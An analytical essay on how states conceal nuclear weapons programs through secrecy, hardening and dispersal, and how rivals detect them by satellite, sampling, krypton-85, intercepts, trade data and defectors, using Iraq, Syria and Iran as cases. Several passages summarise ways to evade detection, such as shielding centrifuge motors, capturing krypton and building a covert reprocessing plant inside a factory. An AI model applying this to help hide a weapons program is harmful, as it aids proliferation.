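New tunnels don't prove nuclear work either. In late November 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security reported that Iran was fencing a deeply buried site near Behjatabad, about 62 km from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible construction had begun in December 2025, between the two wars. The site's location suggested a link to the nuclear program, but the institute said its purpose was unclear. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook that the tunnel entrances resembled those at Iranian missile bases, but that it was too early to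 be sure (*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, 2026).

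## Choosing among secrecy, hardening and dispersal

A state that fears a preventive strike can keep its nuclear work secret, harden its plants with rock, concrete or air defenses, or disperse the work across several sites. Iraq, Syria and Iran combined these protections differently, partly because each tends to weaken the others.

The political scientist Vipin Narang calls states that pursue the bomb in secret "hiders". In *Seeking the Bomb*, he explains that states like Iraq and Syria, with no major power to shelter them, put secrecy ahead of speed and hope to reveal their weapons only once they are finished. Most hiders are caught. By his count in MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, ten of the 19 countries that have tried to build nuclear weapons have succeeded, and South Africa is the only hider among them. Narang partly credits its location in the Southern Hemisphere,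 where American intelligence had poor coverage.

### How each protection weakens the others

Hardening attracts attention. Digging tunnels leaves heaps of rock and requires new roads, and satellites can photograph both for years. Air defenses are even more revealing, because states place them near things they value. The CIA noticed Fordow partly because of an anti-aircraft battery.

A state can reduce this problem with decoys. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* suggests digging underground sites that have no function. An attacker with few penetrating bombs would then have to choose among them. Iran may get some of this benefit without trying, since it has dug many tunnels for missiles, and analysts can't easily tell these from its nuclear tunnels.

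A state can also keep some secrets about a site after it has been discovered. RUSI's *The Challenges Involved in Military Strikes Against Iran’s Nuclear Programme* points out that planners who want to destroy a buried plant need detailed information on its layout and hardening. Analysts have followed six years of construction at Pickaxe Mountain, as Gulf News reported, but they still don't know what is inside.

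Dispersal gives a rival more people to watch and more traffic to follow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) describes this problem for missiles on trucks. The missiles need guards with their own vehicles, and most countries keep the launch crew separate from the warhead crew to prevent accidents. These groups have to communicate, and a rival can intercept their messages and track their vehicles. A dispersed enrichment program has a similar problem, because every site needs guards, power equipment and technicians, and someone has to carry uranium between sites.

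Strict secrecy rules out visible defenses. Tarmiya and al-Kibar had none, so both were easy targets once an attacker chose to bomb them.

### One site, five duplicates or a chain of five

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 10% chance each year of discovering a secret site. The probability that the site stays hidden for *n* years is then 0.9ⁿ, or about 59% for five years.

The historical record is only a crude check on the 10% figure. Foreign governments took about ten years to understand Iraq's enrichment program, six to identify al-Kibar and seven to identify Fordow. That is three discoveries in a combined 23 years, or about 13% a year. But this sample leaves out any program that nobody has found, so it probably overstates the risk of discovery.

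Now suppose the state builds five copies of the plant, each with an independent 10% annual risk of discovery. The chance that the rival finds all five within five years is 0.41⁵, or about 0.01, so the chance that at least one stays hidden is about 0.99. The chance that all five stay hidden is only about 0.07, but the state can accept that if one plant can make enough material for a bomb.

The result is very different if the five sites are successive steps of one chain, from processing ore to assembling the weapon. The state then needs every site, and the chance that the whole chain is untouched is 0.07. By this measure, the state would do better to put all five steps in one building, which would stay hidden with probability 0.59.

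British commandos failed to destroy the Norsk Hydro heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Allies attacked the plant several more times because they believed it was the main chokepoint of Germany's nuclear weapons program.

Dispersed nuclear sites may depend on one another rather than serve as backups. The Cipher Brief described Iran's nuclear work as built to survive because it was spread over several cities: "Knock out one node, and others remain." But the sites it listed did different jobs. Isfahan converted uranium to gas, Natanz and Fordow enriched it, and Arak produced heavy water. Only the two enrichment plants could replace each other, and neither could get new uranium gas without a conversion plant.

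Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium probably protected the program better than the number of its sites did. Once Iran had that material, it no longer needed mines, new uranium gas or most of its centrifuges to make a few bombs, so an attacker had fewer steps to interrupt.

The model so far assumes that building more sites doesn't make each one easier to find. If the extra staff, trucks and purchases raised the risk at each site from 10% to 20% a year, at least one of five duplicates would still stay hidden with probability 0.86. A five-step chain would stay completely hidden with a probability of only about 0.004.

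### What secrecy costs the program

Secrecy also makes the work harder. Managers can't recruit openly or tell suppliers what a part is for, so they get less help when it fails. Although Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability after ten years, she found "gross inefficiencies" in its program. Secrecy was only one cause, since calutrons are slow even when a state builds them openly, and Iraq's enrichment teams quarreled.

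Delay is dangerous because a longer program gives rivals more time to find it. Suppose stricter secrecy halves the yearly risk of discovery from 10% to 5% but makes the program take ten years instead of five. The chance of finishing undetected barely changes, from 0.9⁵, or 0.59, to 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the state must fund another five years of work. If the program takes ten years and the yearly risk stays at 10%, the chance falls to 0.35.

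A state hiding a program therefore has reason to take some precautions and reject others. Running a power line underground costs money but causes little delay, while refusing all foreign help can delay a program by years. In Iraq, the centrifuge group accepted foreign help and advanced quickly, but foreign governments suspected its work before they knew of the calutrons.

### How much hardening helps

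A secret site is lost only if a rival both finds it and destroys it. Its chance of survival is therefore 1 − *F* × *D*, where *F* is the chance that the rival finds it and *D* is the chance that an attack then destroys it.

Suppose a soft site has a 10% yearly risk of discovery, and an attacker who finds it destroys it 95% of the time. The site survives five years with probability 1 − 0.41 × 0.95, or 0.61. Suppose hardening triples the yearly risk to 30%, because of the digging, but cuts the attacker's chance of success to 30%. The attacker will probably find the site within five years (*F* = 0.83), but the site's probability of survival rises to 0.75.

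On these numbers, hardening is worth the attention it attracts, but only if the attacker's chance of destroying the hardened site is below about 47%. This calculation also covers only one raid. If the attacker can strike a second time with the same odds, the hardened site's chance of survival falls to 58%, slightly below the soft site's 59%. The same tunnels could therefore be a good choice against Israel, which lacks the heaviest penetrating bombs, but a poor one against the United States, which has them and can strike repeatedly.

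Survival is also a generous measure of success, since a blocked entrance can stop work in an intact plant.

### When one leak exposes every site

The figure of 0.99 for five duplicates holds only if the risks to each site are independent. In practice the sites usually share a ministry, suppliers, engineers and files, so a well-placed informant or a copy of the right archive can expose them all.

The next table holds each site's total risk of discovery at 10% a year and varies the share that comes from a leak exposing all five sites at once.

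| Yearly chance of a leak that exposes all five | At least one hidden after five years | All five hidden after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 8% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A shared leak can expose every plant of a state that relies on duplicates. Dispersal raised the chance of keeping at least one plant hidden from 0.59 to 0.99. A 5% yearly risk of a shared leak removes more than half of that gain, and an 8% risk removes about five-sixths of it. At a 5% yearly risk, building more plants can't raise the chance above 0.77, because that is the chance of avoiding a shared leak for five years.

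The effect is reversed for a chain, which does better with one shared danger than with five separate ones at the same total risk per site. The last column rises because any single discovery already breaks the chain, so it matters less if the same leak exposes the other steps.

Iran kept records that could expose several secret projects in a single leak. The archive that Israel seized in 2018 included a table from about 2002 listing the major parts of the Amad Plan, Iran's early weapons program, and a photograph of the support buildings at what became Fordow. Albright and colleagues believe that neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA had known of the Al Ghadir project, or its role in the Amad Plan, before the seizure. The Fordow plant had by then been public for more than eight years, so the archive mainly revealed its original purpose. If Israel had obtained the same files in 2004, it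 might have learned of several projects at once while they were still secret.

A state can reduce this risk by giving each site its own staff, suppliers and records. But then it loses much of the benefit of copying a plant, since engineers at one site can't learn from mistakes at another. Iraq built Ash Sharqat from Tarmiya's plans, which saved design work but meant anyone with those plans would have known what both plants were for.

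### Why Iraq, Syria and Iran chose differently

Narang's theory explains why states hide their nuclear programs. According to a review from NDU Press (2024), it holds that a state's path to nuclear weapons depends on the threats it faces, its alliances, agreement at home, its vulnerability to intervention and whether a superpower protects it. Whether a state that hides its program digs a tunnel or disguises a building depends more on the technology it uses, its suppliers, its terrain and the attacker it expects.

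| Program | Secrecy | Hardening | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981–1991 | Main protection | Little | Several enrichment methods and an unfinished backup plant |
| Syria, about 2001–2007 | Almost the only protection | Little | One reactor, with fuel work elsewhere |
| Iran at Fordow, until 2009 | Strong | Strong | A second enrichment plant besides Natanz |
| Iran since 2009 | Partial, mainly about what is inside known sites | Main protection | Several sites and a stock of uranium it can move |

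Iraq relied on secrecy rather than underground plants because its calutrons needed large halls and a great deal of power, which would have made building underground expensive. It could get much of what it needed as ordinary industrial goods, so it could try several methods of enriching uranium at once. Using different methods protected Iraq better than building identical plants might have, because a rival looking for one method could miss another.

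Syria had fewer options. Its reactor needed cooling water, so it had to be near the Euphrates or another large source. Syria also relied on North Korean help, and building a second reactor would have required more of the contacts that first alerted American analysts. Air defenses at the site might not have stopped Israel, which blinded the ones Syria had elsewhere.

Syria may also have thought it could bear losing its reactor. Narang told MIT News that leaders who hide programs often expect to "lose the program but not the regime" if they are caught. Assad lost his reactor in 2007 and stayed in power for another 17 years.

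Iran had better conditions for building underground. A centrifuge plant is compact enough to fit in a tunnel, Iran has plenty of mountains, and it learned to make its own centrifuges, so it could equip a second site without a foreign supplier. RANE's *Iran U.S. The Intelligence Problem* (2009) argued that Iran drew lessons from the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the later American air campaigns, and combined hardening and redundancy with deception. Iran Watch's *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* concluded that, although a single raid had been enough at Osirak, an attack on Iran would probably require several simultaneous strikes.

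Analysts classify Iran's strategy differently, perhaps because it changed over time. The Washington Institute describes Iran's nuclear work from 1999 to 2003, and perhaps until 2009, as an attempt at "sneak-out", or secretly producing weapons-grade material at an undeclared plant. Narang lists Iran among the "hedgers", states that assemble what they need for a bomb without deciding to build one. Iran later enriched uranium openly at plants it had declared, so both descriptions can be right.

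Albright and colleagues think Iran also expected that, if rivals found Fordow, it could protect the plant by denying any link to weapons, cleaning up the site and letting inspectors in. The civilian atomic agency owned the plant by then, which made the denial easier to believe. They infer this plan from what Iran did, but the approach worked well enough for Iran to keep the plant after its exposure.

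### Do better sensors and weapons defeat both?

All these calculations depend on how well attackers can find and destroy their targets. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it much harder for states to hide and protect nuclear weapons. They were writing about finished arsenals, but states protect arsenals and secret plants in many of the same ways.

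*The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* argues that more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective. It estimates that the most powerful warhead on the best American land-based missile had a 54% chance of destroying a Soviet missile silo in 1985, and that an American land-based warhead had about a 75% chance by 2018. In the paper's model, a 1985 attack with two warheads for each of 200 silos leaves 42 intact (200 × 0.46²), while a comparable attack in 2018 could destroy them all.

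Part of the change comes from fewer near misses. A warhead that misses can throw up dust that wrecks the warheads behind it, which used to limit an attacker to about two per silo. More accurate warheads let an attacker use three or more. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, put the chance that two warheads destroy a silo at 96%, up from 79% in 1985. That would still leave about eight of 200 silos intact, so destroying all of them also depends on other advances, such as better fuses, extra warheads and quick replacement of missiles that fail.

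Accuracy also reduces the force an attacker needs. The destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker use one-eighth of the yield. Press expects conventional weapons to threaten more nuclear sites as accuracy improves.

Lieber and Press base their case against concealment on sensors. They calculated that American radar satellites could image the roads around North Korea's missile bases at least once every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the country's whole road network continuously. They also pointed to sensors that can identify vapors leaking from a plant or reveal underground structures. They concluded that "hardening has been negated, and concealment is under great duress".

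The physicist Rachel Carr and the nuclear engineer Thomas MacDonald accepted the point about silos but thought it mattered little, because only the United States and Russia keep a significant share of their weapons in them. Lieber and Press replied that many states still depend on hardened aircraft shelters, bunkers and command posts. Carr and MacDonald also objected that the article listed improvements in finding targets without comparing them with improvements in concealment.

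MacDonald (2021) later made part of that comparison in his MIT doctoral thesis. He simulated radar satellites tracking mobile missile launchers and found that an attacker would need 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. The defender could defeat the satellites with cheap countermeasures, some of which it already had. Even in a 90-minute gap between images, a truck traveling at 40 km/h can go 60 km.

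Press responds to this kind of study by arguing that analysts should not judge one sensor on its own. The United States hunts mobile targets with many sensors at once, after learning its rivals' routes and routines in peacetime. He cites the Cold War, when the United States at times tracked all Soviet submarines while many outside experts thought submarines were almost invulnerable. His objection is reasonable, but his own claim is hard to test because he says only a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the current balance precisely.

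States that hide their weapons also adapt. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”*, noted that Lieber and Press had declared in 2006 that Russia could no longer count on its nuclear deterrent surviving an attack. Ten years later they wrote more cautiously of a trend in that direction, perhaps because Russia had moved more of its missiles to sea or onto roads. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect new technology both to improve surveillance and to offer new ways to deceive it.

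The 2026 war with Iran was a large test, though of conventional missiles. According to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), American intelligence agencies judged in May that Iran still had about 70% of both its mobile launchers and its prewar missiles, and had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites. The White House disputed this and insisted that Iran's military had been "crushed". In November, Ynet reported a US estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its prewar stock. Some may be new, since The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* reported that key weapons factories had survived.

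If the intelligence is right, mobility and deep tunnels still protect a large force from two of the world's most capable air forces. Accuracy helps less against a deep tunnel than against a silo, whose top is at the surface. Precise bombs can close a tunnel's entrances, but the owner may be able to reopen them by digging.

A secret nuclear plant can't move, so in that respect it is more exposed than a missile force. An attack on a program can also succeed by destroying one essential plant, while an attack on a finished arsenal fails if even a few weapons survive. Better sensors therefore threaten plants more than they threaten launchers, unless the plants are deep underground. Enriched uranium is harder to target, since Iran could load enough for a bomb onto a single truck.

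## Detection by satellite, sampling, intercepts and trade records

A rival searching for a secret plant looks for its signatures, the traces that the work leaves outside the building. Construction, purchases and messages between engineers can be detected years before a plant produces anything. A reactor's heat and the gas released by reprocessing appear only once the plant is running, which may be too late for a preventive strike. The early traces leave more time for a strike but are easier to mistake for innocent activity.

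### Photographs, radar and heat

Optical satellites are good at finding construction, but they cannot photograph work done under a roof. When the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited North Korea's Yongbyon complex in 2010, his hosts showed him the site of a new reactor that analysts had already identified from overhead images. The pit was about 40 by 50 meters and 7 meters deep. They also showed him a centrifuge plant, where roughly 2,000 machines had been installed indoors. Arms Control Wonk (2010) estimated that the North could have installed them at a rate of one cascade a month.

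Analysts can learn more from satellite images once they know where a plant is. Images with one-meter resolution show the production areas of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta well enough to estimate its scale, according to Habib. For Natanz in Iran, analysts first needed an opposition group to reveal the location.

Cloud and darkness block ordinary cameras. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they can detect new buildings, heaps of rock and vehicles at night or in bad weather. But the echoes come mostly from surfaces, so radar can't show what is inside a building or a mountain.

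Infrared satellites can look for waste heat leaving a building or flowing into a river or the sea, as the MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp explains in MIT News' *Explained*. They work best against reactors. The older reactor at Yongbyon can make up to 6 kg of plutonium a year, according to 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021). At one gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, it would average about 16 megawatts of heat. But a reactor gives off heat only when it runs, so no thermal sensor could have found Al-Kibar, which never ran.

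A running centrifuge plant gives off little heat. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts its power use at about 160 watts per square meter, similar to that of a food services business. Noon sunlight can deliver about 1,000 watts per square meter of roof. The paper concludes that infrared imaging cannot detect such a plant.

Researchers faced this problem in 2018 when they studied satellite images of a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The building gave off heat all year, according to The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018). If it held one floor of centrifuges like Pakistan's P-2, its size suggested that it could produce 20% more than the enlarged plant at Yongbyon. But Jeffrey Lewis, one of the researchers, said he could not tell whether it was an enrichment plant.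 The heat showed that the building was in use, but many factories are warm all year.

### Why centrifuges are the hardest to find

The plants in the next table differ in output, so it gives only a rough comparison.

| Plant | Floor area | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, about one bomb's worth of uranium a year | 500 square meters | 0.2 megawatts of electricity |
| Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya | Several large halls | At least several megawatts of electricity |
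| The reactor Hecker saw under construction | Foundation of about 780 square meters | 100 megawatts of heat |
| K-25, the American gaseous-diffusion plant of 1945 | About 178,000 square meters | Nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit |

The calutron figures are less exact than the others. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies. Even at an assumed 5 kilowatts each, they would together draw 7.5 megawatts, nearly 40 times as much as the centrifuge plant, and the magnets would need more. Inspectors later blew up more than 50,000 square meters of floor space across Iraq's whole program, 100 times the area of the centrifuge plant, though calutrons took up only part of it.

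A reactor can be almost as compact as a small centrifuge plant, but its heat makes it detectable. In this example, the reactor produces more than 300 times as much heat per square meter of floor.

K-25 employed 12,000 people and could enrich enough uranium for about 20 weapons a year, according to a 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Roughly 2,500 modern centrifuges could do the same work in a hall of about 2,300 square meters, the size of a high-school gymnasium.

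Habib also studied whether the magnetic field of their motors could reveal centrifuges. He calculated that a sensor could detect 1,000 unshielded machines from about 1 to 2 km away, depending on the background noise, most of which comes from lightning. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, and the fields of many motors partly cancel out, so a plant with ten times as many machines would be detectable only about 1.5 times as far away. Putting each motor in an aluminum case 10 mm thick would cut the range for 1,000 machines to 150 meters or less, and a 50 mm case would cut it to under 10 meters.

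### Uranium particles

Inspectors inside a building can wipe its surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can then measure the isotopes in any uranium particles on it. A particle with a much higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium shows that someone enriched uranium, though not necessarily in that building. After Natanz became public, inspectors in Iran found traces of highly enriched uranium that suggested some of the equipment had come from abroad. Iran had bought centrifuge parts from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built Pakistan's plant with stolen designs.

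In 2008 Wood and colleagues noted reports that documents from North Korea carried particles of highly enriched uranium, although no evidence of an enrichment plant there had emerged. Two years later North Korea showed Hecker an enrichment plant. The particles were a useful warning, but they did not indicate where to look for a plant.

Swipe sampling is very sensitive, but someone has to reach the right room to take the samples. A state can refuse access, clean up first or, as Iraq did, filter the air. In Syria, inspectors found uranium particles at al-Kibar only after Israel had destroyed the reactor.

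Sampling outside air can't find a centrifuge plant unless someone already knows roughly where it is. Uranium gas that leaks from a plant reacts with moisture to form hydrogen fluoride and a fine dust called uranyl fluoride. The hydrogen fluoride soon sticks to soil or buildings. The dust can drift, and its chemical form occurs only in uranium processing, but so little gas escapes that Wood and colleagues judged the dust undetectable more than a few kilometers away.

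In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp (2008) proposed looking for the conversion plants that make uranium gas by detecting the UO2F2 dust they release. He later suggested spreading small, solar-powered detectors around a country. If one found the dust, analysts could use weather records to trace it to a few buildings, which inspectors could ask to enter. In 2018, detectors sensitive and cheap enough for this still had to be developed. They would also miss the program of a state that already had enough enriched uranium gas, as Iran did by 2025, because it could leave its conversion plant idle.

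In *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), Kemp noted that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for finding secret nuclear work through environmental samples. He cited cost, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about the signals and simple countermeasures.

### Krypton-85

Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that travels much farther. It has a half-life of 10.8 years and stays in used reactor fuel until someone cuts the fuel open. It hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters don't catch it and rain doesn't wash it out of the air. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, reports that fuel holding 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium contains about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, and that a plant normally releases all of it.

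During the Cold War, Britain sent Canberra bombers over the Soviet Union to collect air in pressure bottles. In the 1980s, independent American scientists estimated Soviet plutonium production from the krypton in the atmosphere, after subtracting the American share.

The method has since become less sensitive because decades of reprocessing have raised the background level of krypton-85 in the air. *Characterizing the Global Krypton Background* (Schöppner, Walker and Glaser, 2015) puts that level at about 1.5 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per cubic meter of air in the Northern Hemisphere. A sensor has to pick out a small, brief rise above it.

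Kemp's *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* (2008) measured how well air sampling works. He used air measurements from Tsukuba, Japan, to look for releases from the reprocessing plant at Tokai, and recommended a detection threshold of 0.14 becquerels per cubic meter, about a tenth of the background level.

| Plutonium separated per day | Time to separate 8 kg | Chance of detection |
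|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 80 days | 10% |
| 300 g | 27 days | 50% |
| 900 g | 9 days | 80% |

The smallest release Kemp could detect corresponded to separating 45 g of plutonium a day, and the chance of detecting it was about 0.6%. A state that separated 8 kg evenly over a year would average 22 g a day, less than half that amount. Working in short bursts would make it easier to detect, but the wind would still have to carry the release to a detector, and Kemp found that weather largely determined the detection rate.

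Detection also becomes less likely with distance. Weekly samples around the Karlsruhe plant in West Germany in the 1980s suggest that a sensor within a kilometer would have had an 80–90% chance of detecting the separation of 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium in a week. The chance would have been 40% at 39 km and 15% at 130 km.

A state could also try to capture the krypton. Cooling the exhaust until the krypton condenses can remove 99% or more, which would make a plant separating 300 g a day look like one separating 3 g. Schoeppner notes that no reprocessing plant is believed to do this routinely. Explosive ozone can build up during the process. There is also little experience with it on a large scale, so a secret plant would be relying on a prototype that could fail and release a lot of krypton at once.

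Satellite photographs may not reveal a reprocessing plant if krypton sampling fails to detect it. Schoeppner describes a design for a "quick and simple" plant inside an existing factory, using tanks and equipment from the wine, dairy or oil industries. In theory, a state could build it in four to six months and separate 8 kg of plutonium in about a week, with little protection for the workers. It would look like any other factory from above. The state would still need used fuel, so its rivals could look for the reactor instead.

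### Intercepts and trade records

Intercepted communications can expose a project before it emits any heat or gas, and they can be collected from thousands of kilometers away. Even without reading the messages, an analyst may notice that a uranium laboratory has started calling a tunneling company. The content of the messages can reveal what a building is for, which is often unclear from a photograph. Encryption, couriers and buried cables make interception harder, but couriers also slow the work.

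Governments rarely reveal intercepts, because a target that learns how it was overheard can change its habits. This makes it hard to measure how often intercepts have exposed nuclear programs. Kemp told MIT News that "traditional intelligence", which includes informants as well as intercepts, had provided the most powerful insights into Iran's program, ahead of inspections. He thought such methods had a chance of detecting a program because producing fissile material takes many people and a long time, but called them unreliable in closed societies such as North Korea.

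Trade records can also expose a program early. Allison and Herzog write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that intelligence agencies use software to search trade, financial and shipping data for illicit purchases. A single order for steel or pumps is weak evidence, but several orders that together match a centrifuge's parts list are hard to explain any other way.

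Searching trade records works only if the state buys what the searchers are looking for. Kemp argued in a 2014 article that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few engineers and modest technical means.

A state that avoids controlled materials may have to use less capable centrifuges. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). By Habib's figures, that would require about 125 modern European centrifuges with carbon-fiber rotors, 1,000 P-2s with rotors of maraging steel (an especially strong alloy), or 1,700 to 5,000 P-1s, Pakistan's earlier aluminum model. At half a square meter each, even 5,000 machines would fit in 2,500 square meters, so the plant would still be easy to hide.

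Kemp argues that states could develop their own centrifuges, but several chose to buy help. Iran and Libya bought from Khan, and Iraq turned to German engineers. Trade records may therefore make it easier to detect a state that is in a hurry than one willing to spend years developing its own machines.

Trade records are less useful once a state makes its own centrifuges, as Iran does. Iran Watch calculated that if Iran had secretly made 10% more machines than it installed at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025, it would have more than 1,300 spare advanced centrifuges. That is far more than the single cascade it would need to finish enriching its 60% uranium.

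### Cues and false alarms

Searching a whole country is much harder than checking one building. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which hides a centrifuge plant, and a sensor detects the plant 90% of the time but wrongly flags an ordinary building 1% of the time. The sensor would flag about 1,000 ordinary buildings, so the chance that a given flagged building is the plant would be less than one in 1,000.

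Suppose an informant or an intercept provides a first clue, or cue, that narrows the search to 50 buildings, one of which is the plant. The same sensor would then be useful, because a building it flagged would have about a 65% chance of being the plant.

A second sensor can also help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's. With the same 1% error rate, it would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about ten. But two sensors that both react to heat would probably flag the same bakeries and laundries.

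Schoeppner estimated that testing about 50 air samples a day for krypton-85, taken at random places across 10 million square kilometers (roughly the area of the United States or China), would detect a sizable reprocessing plant with 90% probability. The same number of samples would have about a 50% chance of detecting a plant that separates one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, and raising that chance to 90% would take about 150 samples a day. *Present and future potential of krypton-85* favors such mobile sampling because a network of fixed stations seems too expensive.

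Kemp's recommended threshold for krypton has a theoretical false-alarm rate of 0.05%. At 150 samples a day, it would produce about 27 false alarms a year, and legal reprocessing plants would cause more. Someone would have to investigate each one, perhaps in a country that did not want inspectors.

In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American agencies believed an underground site near Kumchangni, in North Korea, was a nuclear weapons plant. The report set off intense diplomacy, according to Arms Control Wonk (2014). American inspectors visited in 1999 and found empty tunnels. If the United States had bombed the site because of this false alarm, it would have risked a war over a site with no nuclear equipment.

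The best-known discoveries combined several kinds of evidence. Satellites found the building at al-Kibar, but photographs from the ground showed the reactor inside. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program* used government budget documents to follow Pakistan's plans for a large enrichment plant, and satellite images to examine a construction site near Kahuta that was probably another centrifuge plant. Even with both sources, it could not determine whether Pakistan was building one plant or two.

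Evidence sometimes suggests that a hidden plant exists without showing where it is. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) described a common view that North Korea had at least as much enrichment capacity outside Yongbyon as inside it. Analysts disagreed about where any outside capacity was located.

### A model of the race between hiders and detectors

Allison and Herzog modeled how AI and other technologies might change the chance of detection. One score, *P*, measures how well technology helps a state hide a weapons program, and another, *D*, measures how well it helps others detect one. *P* − *D* is positive when the hiders are ahead. The model starts in 2025 with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so detectors lead by 30 points.

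The hiders' score rises smoothly and levels off near 120. The detectors' score, *D*, rises in jumps because governments have often upgraded detection after crises. In the ordinary case, *D* rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the "moonshot" case, with heavy early investment, it rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

The chance of detecting an attempt is

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(κ(*P* − *D*)))

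where κ sets how sharply the odds change as one side pulls ahead. It is 0.4 in the ordinary case and 0.6 with the moonshot. When the detectors are far ahead the chance is close to 100%, and when the hiders are far ahead it falls to 10%.

The model assumes one secret attempt worldwide every 20 years on average. Some runs add "opportunism", which raises this rate up to fourfold as the hiders gain a large lead. The hiders' score initially doubles about every three years in the "limited" AI scenario, every 25 months in the "disruptive" scenario and every seven months in the "transformative" scenario. The seven-month figure is based on how fast some AI capabilities were doubling in 2025.

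The results are the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

| AI scenario | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades with opportunism | Moonshot with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detectors can contain the risk if AI progresses moderately. If it progresses very fast, they expect controls on AI and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons to help more than better detectors. They also find that making an upgrade two years earlier can reduce risk more than doubling the upgrade's size would.

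Without opportunism, the results depend almost entirely on how long the hiders are ahead. During those years, the expected number of undetected attempts rises by about 0.045 a year (0.05 attempts a year times a 90% chance of escaping detection). With limited AI, the hiders take the lead after 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years and an expected 0.17 undetected attempts. With transformative AI, they take it after about one year, which leaves about nine years and an expected 0.40.

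Whether detectors stay ahead therefore depends largely on scores that nobody can measure. The moonshot raises the detectors' score to 82, but the hiders' score can reach 120, so the moonshot cannot keep detectors ahead if AI progresses fast enough. The ceiling of 120 is an assumed value that stands in for physical limits on producing material. With a ceiling below 82, the detectors would eventually regain the lead even in the fastest scenario.

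The model also assumes that progress in AI makes a nuclear program easier to hide. An AI system might help engineers design a centrifuge or choose suppliers, but it would not stop a reactor from giving off heat. Allison and Herzog acknowledge the argument that states may struggle to use new technologies in nuclear programs, but reply that general-purpose AI is easier to adopt than specialized equipment. They present the model as a way to compare policies and do not claim it predicts the future.

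The starting assumptions about detection are optimistic. With detectors 30 points ahead, the equation gives a chance of detection above 99.99%, although Allison and Herzog say they chose κ to match a target of about 90%. Such a high chance is hard to reconcile with Kemp's view that secret centrifuge plants are enormously difficult to detect.

One of their sensitivity results also conflicts with the equation. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in the equation, when the hiders are far ahead, this change lowers the chance of escaping detection only from 90% to 85%, which reduces the expected number of undetected attempts by about 6%.

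For a government planning a preventive strike, the model's biggest omission is when detection happens. It classifies each attempt only as detected or undetected, so finding a reactor in its first year of construction counts the same as finding it the week before it starts operating.

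## Defectors, dissidents and seized archives

Satellite images can reveal a building, as they did at al-Kibar, and samples can show that someone has processed uranium, but they seldom show what the owner intends. Insiders and internal documents can reveal a program's purpose, who runs it, how far it has progressed and what it plans to build next. But informants sometimes lie or repeat gossip as fact, and documents can be forged. Governments have dismissed accurate evidence of this kind and have gone to war partly because of false evidence.

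### The engineer who described the calutrons

In May 1991, while the IAEA's first inspection team was in Iraq, an Iraqi electrical engineer drove to an American checkpoint in the north of the country and asked for asylum. He told American officials that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, he was one of at least three officials with detailed knowledge of the program who fled to allied intelligence agencies after the war.

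The Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991) called the defector a senior scientist. Other accounts describe him as a young engineer who had trained abroad and went home in 1990 to get his family out. They say the authorities then forced him into the secret program.

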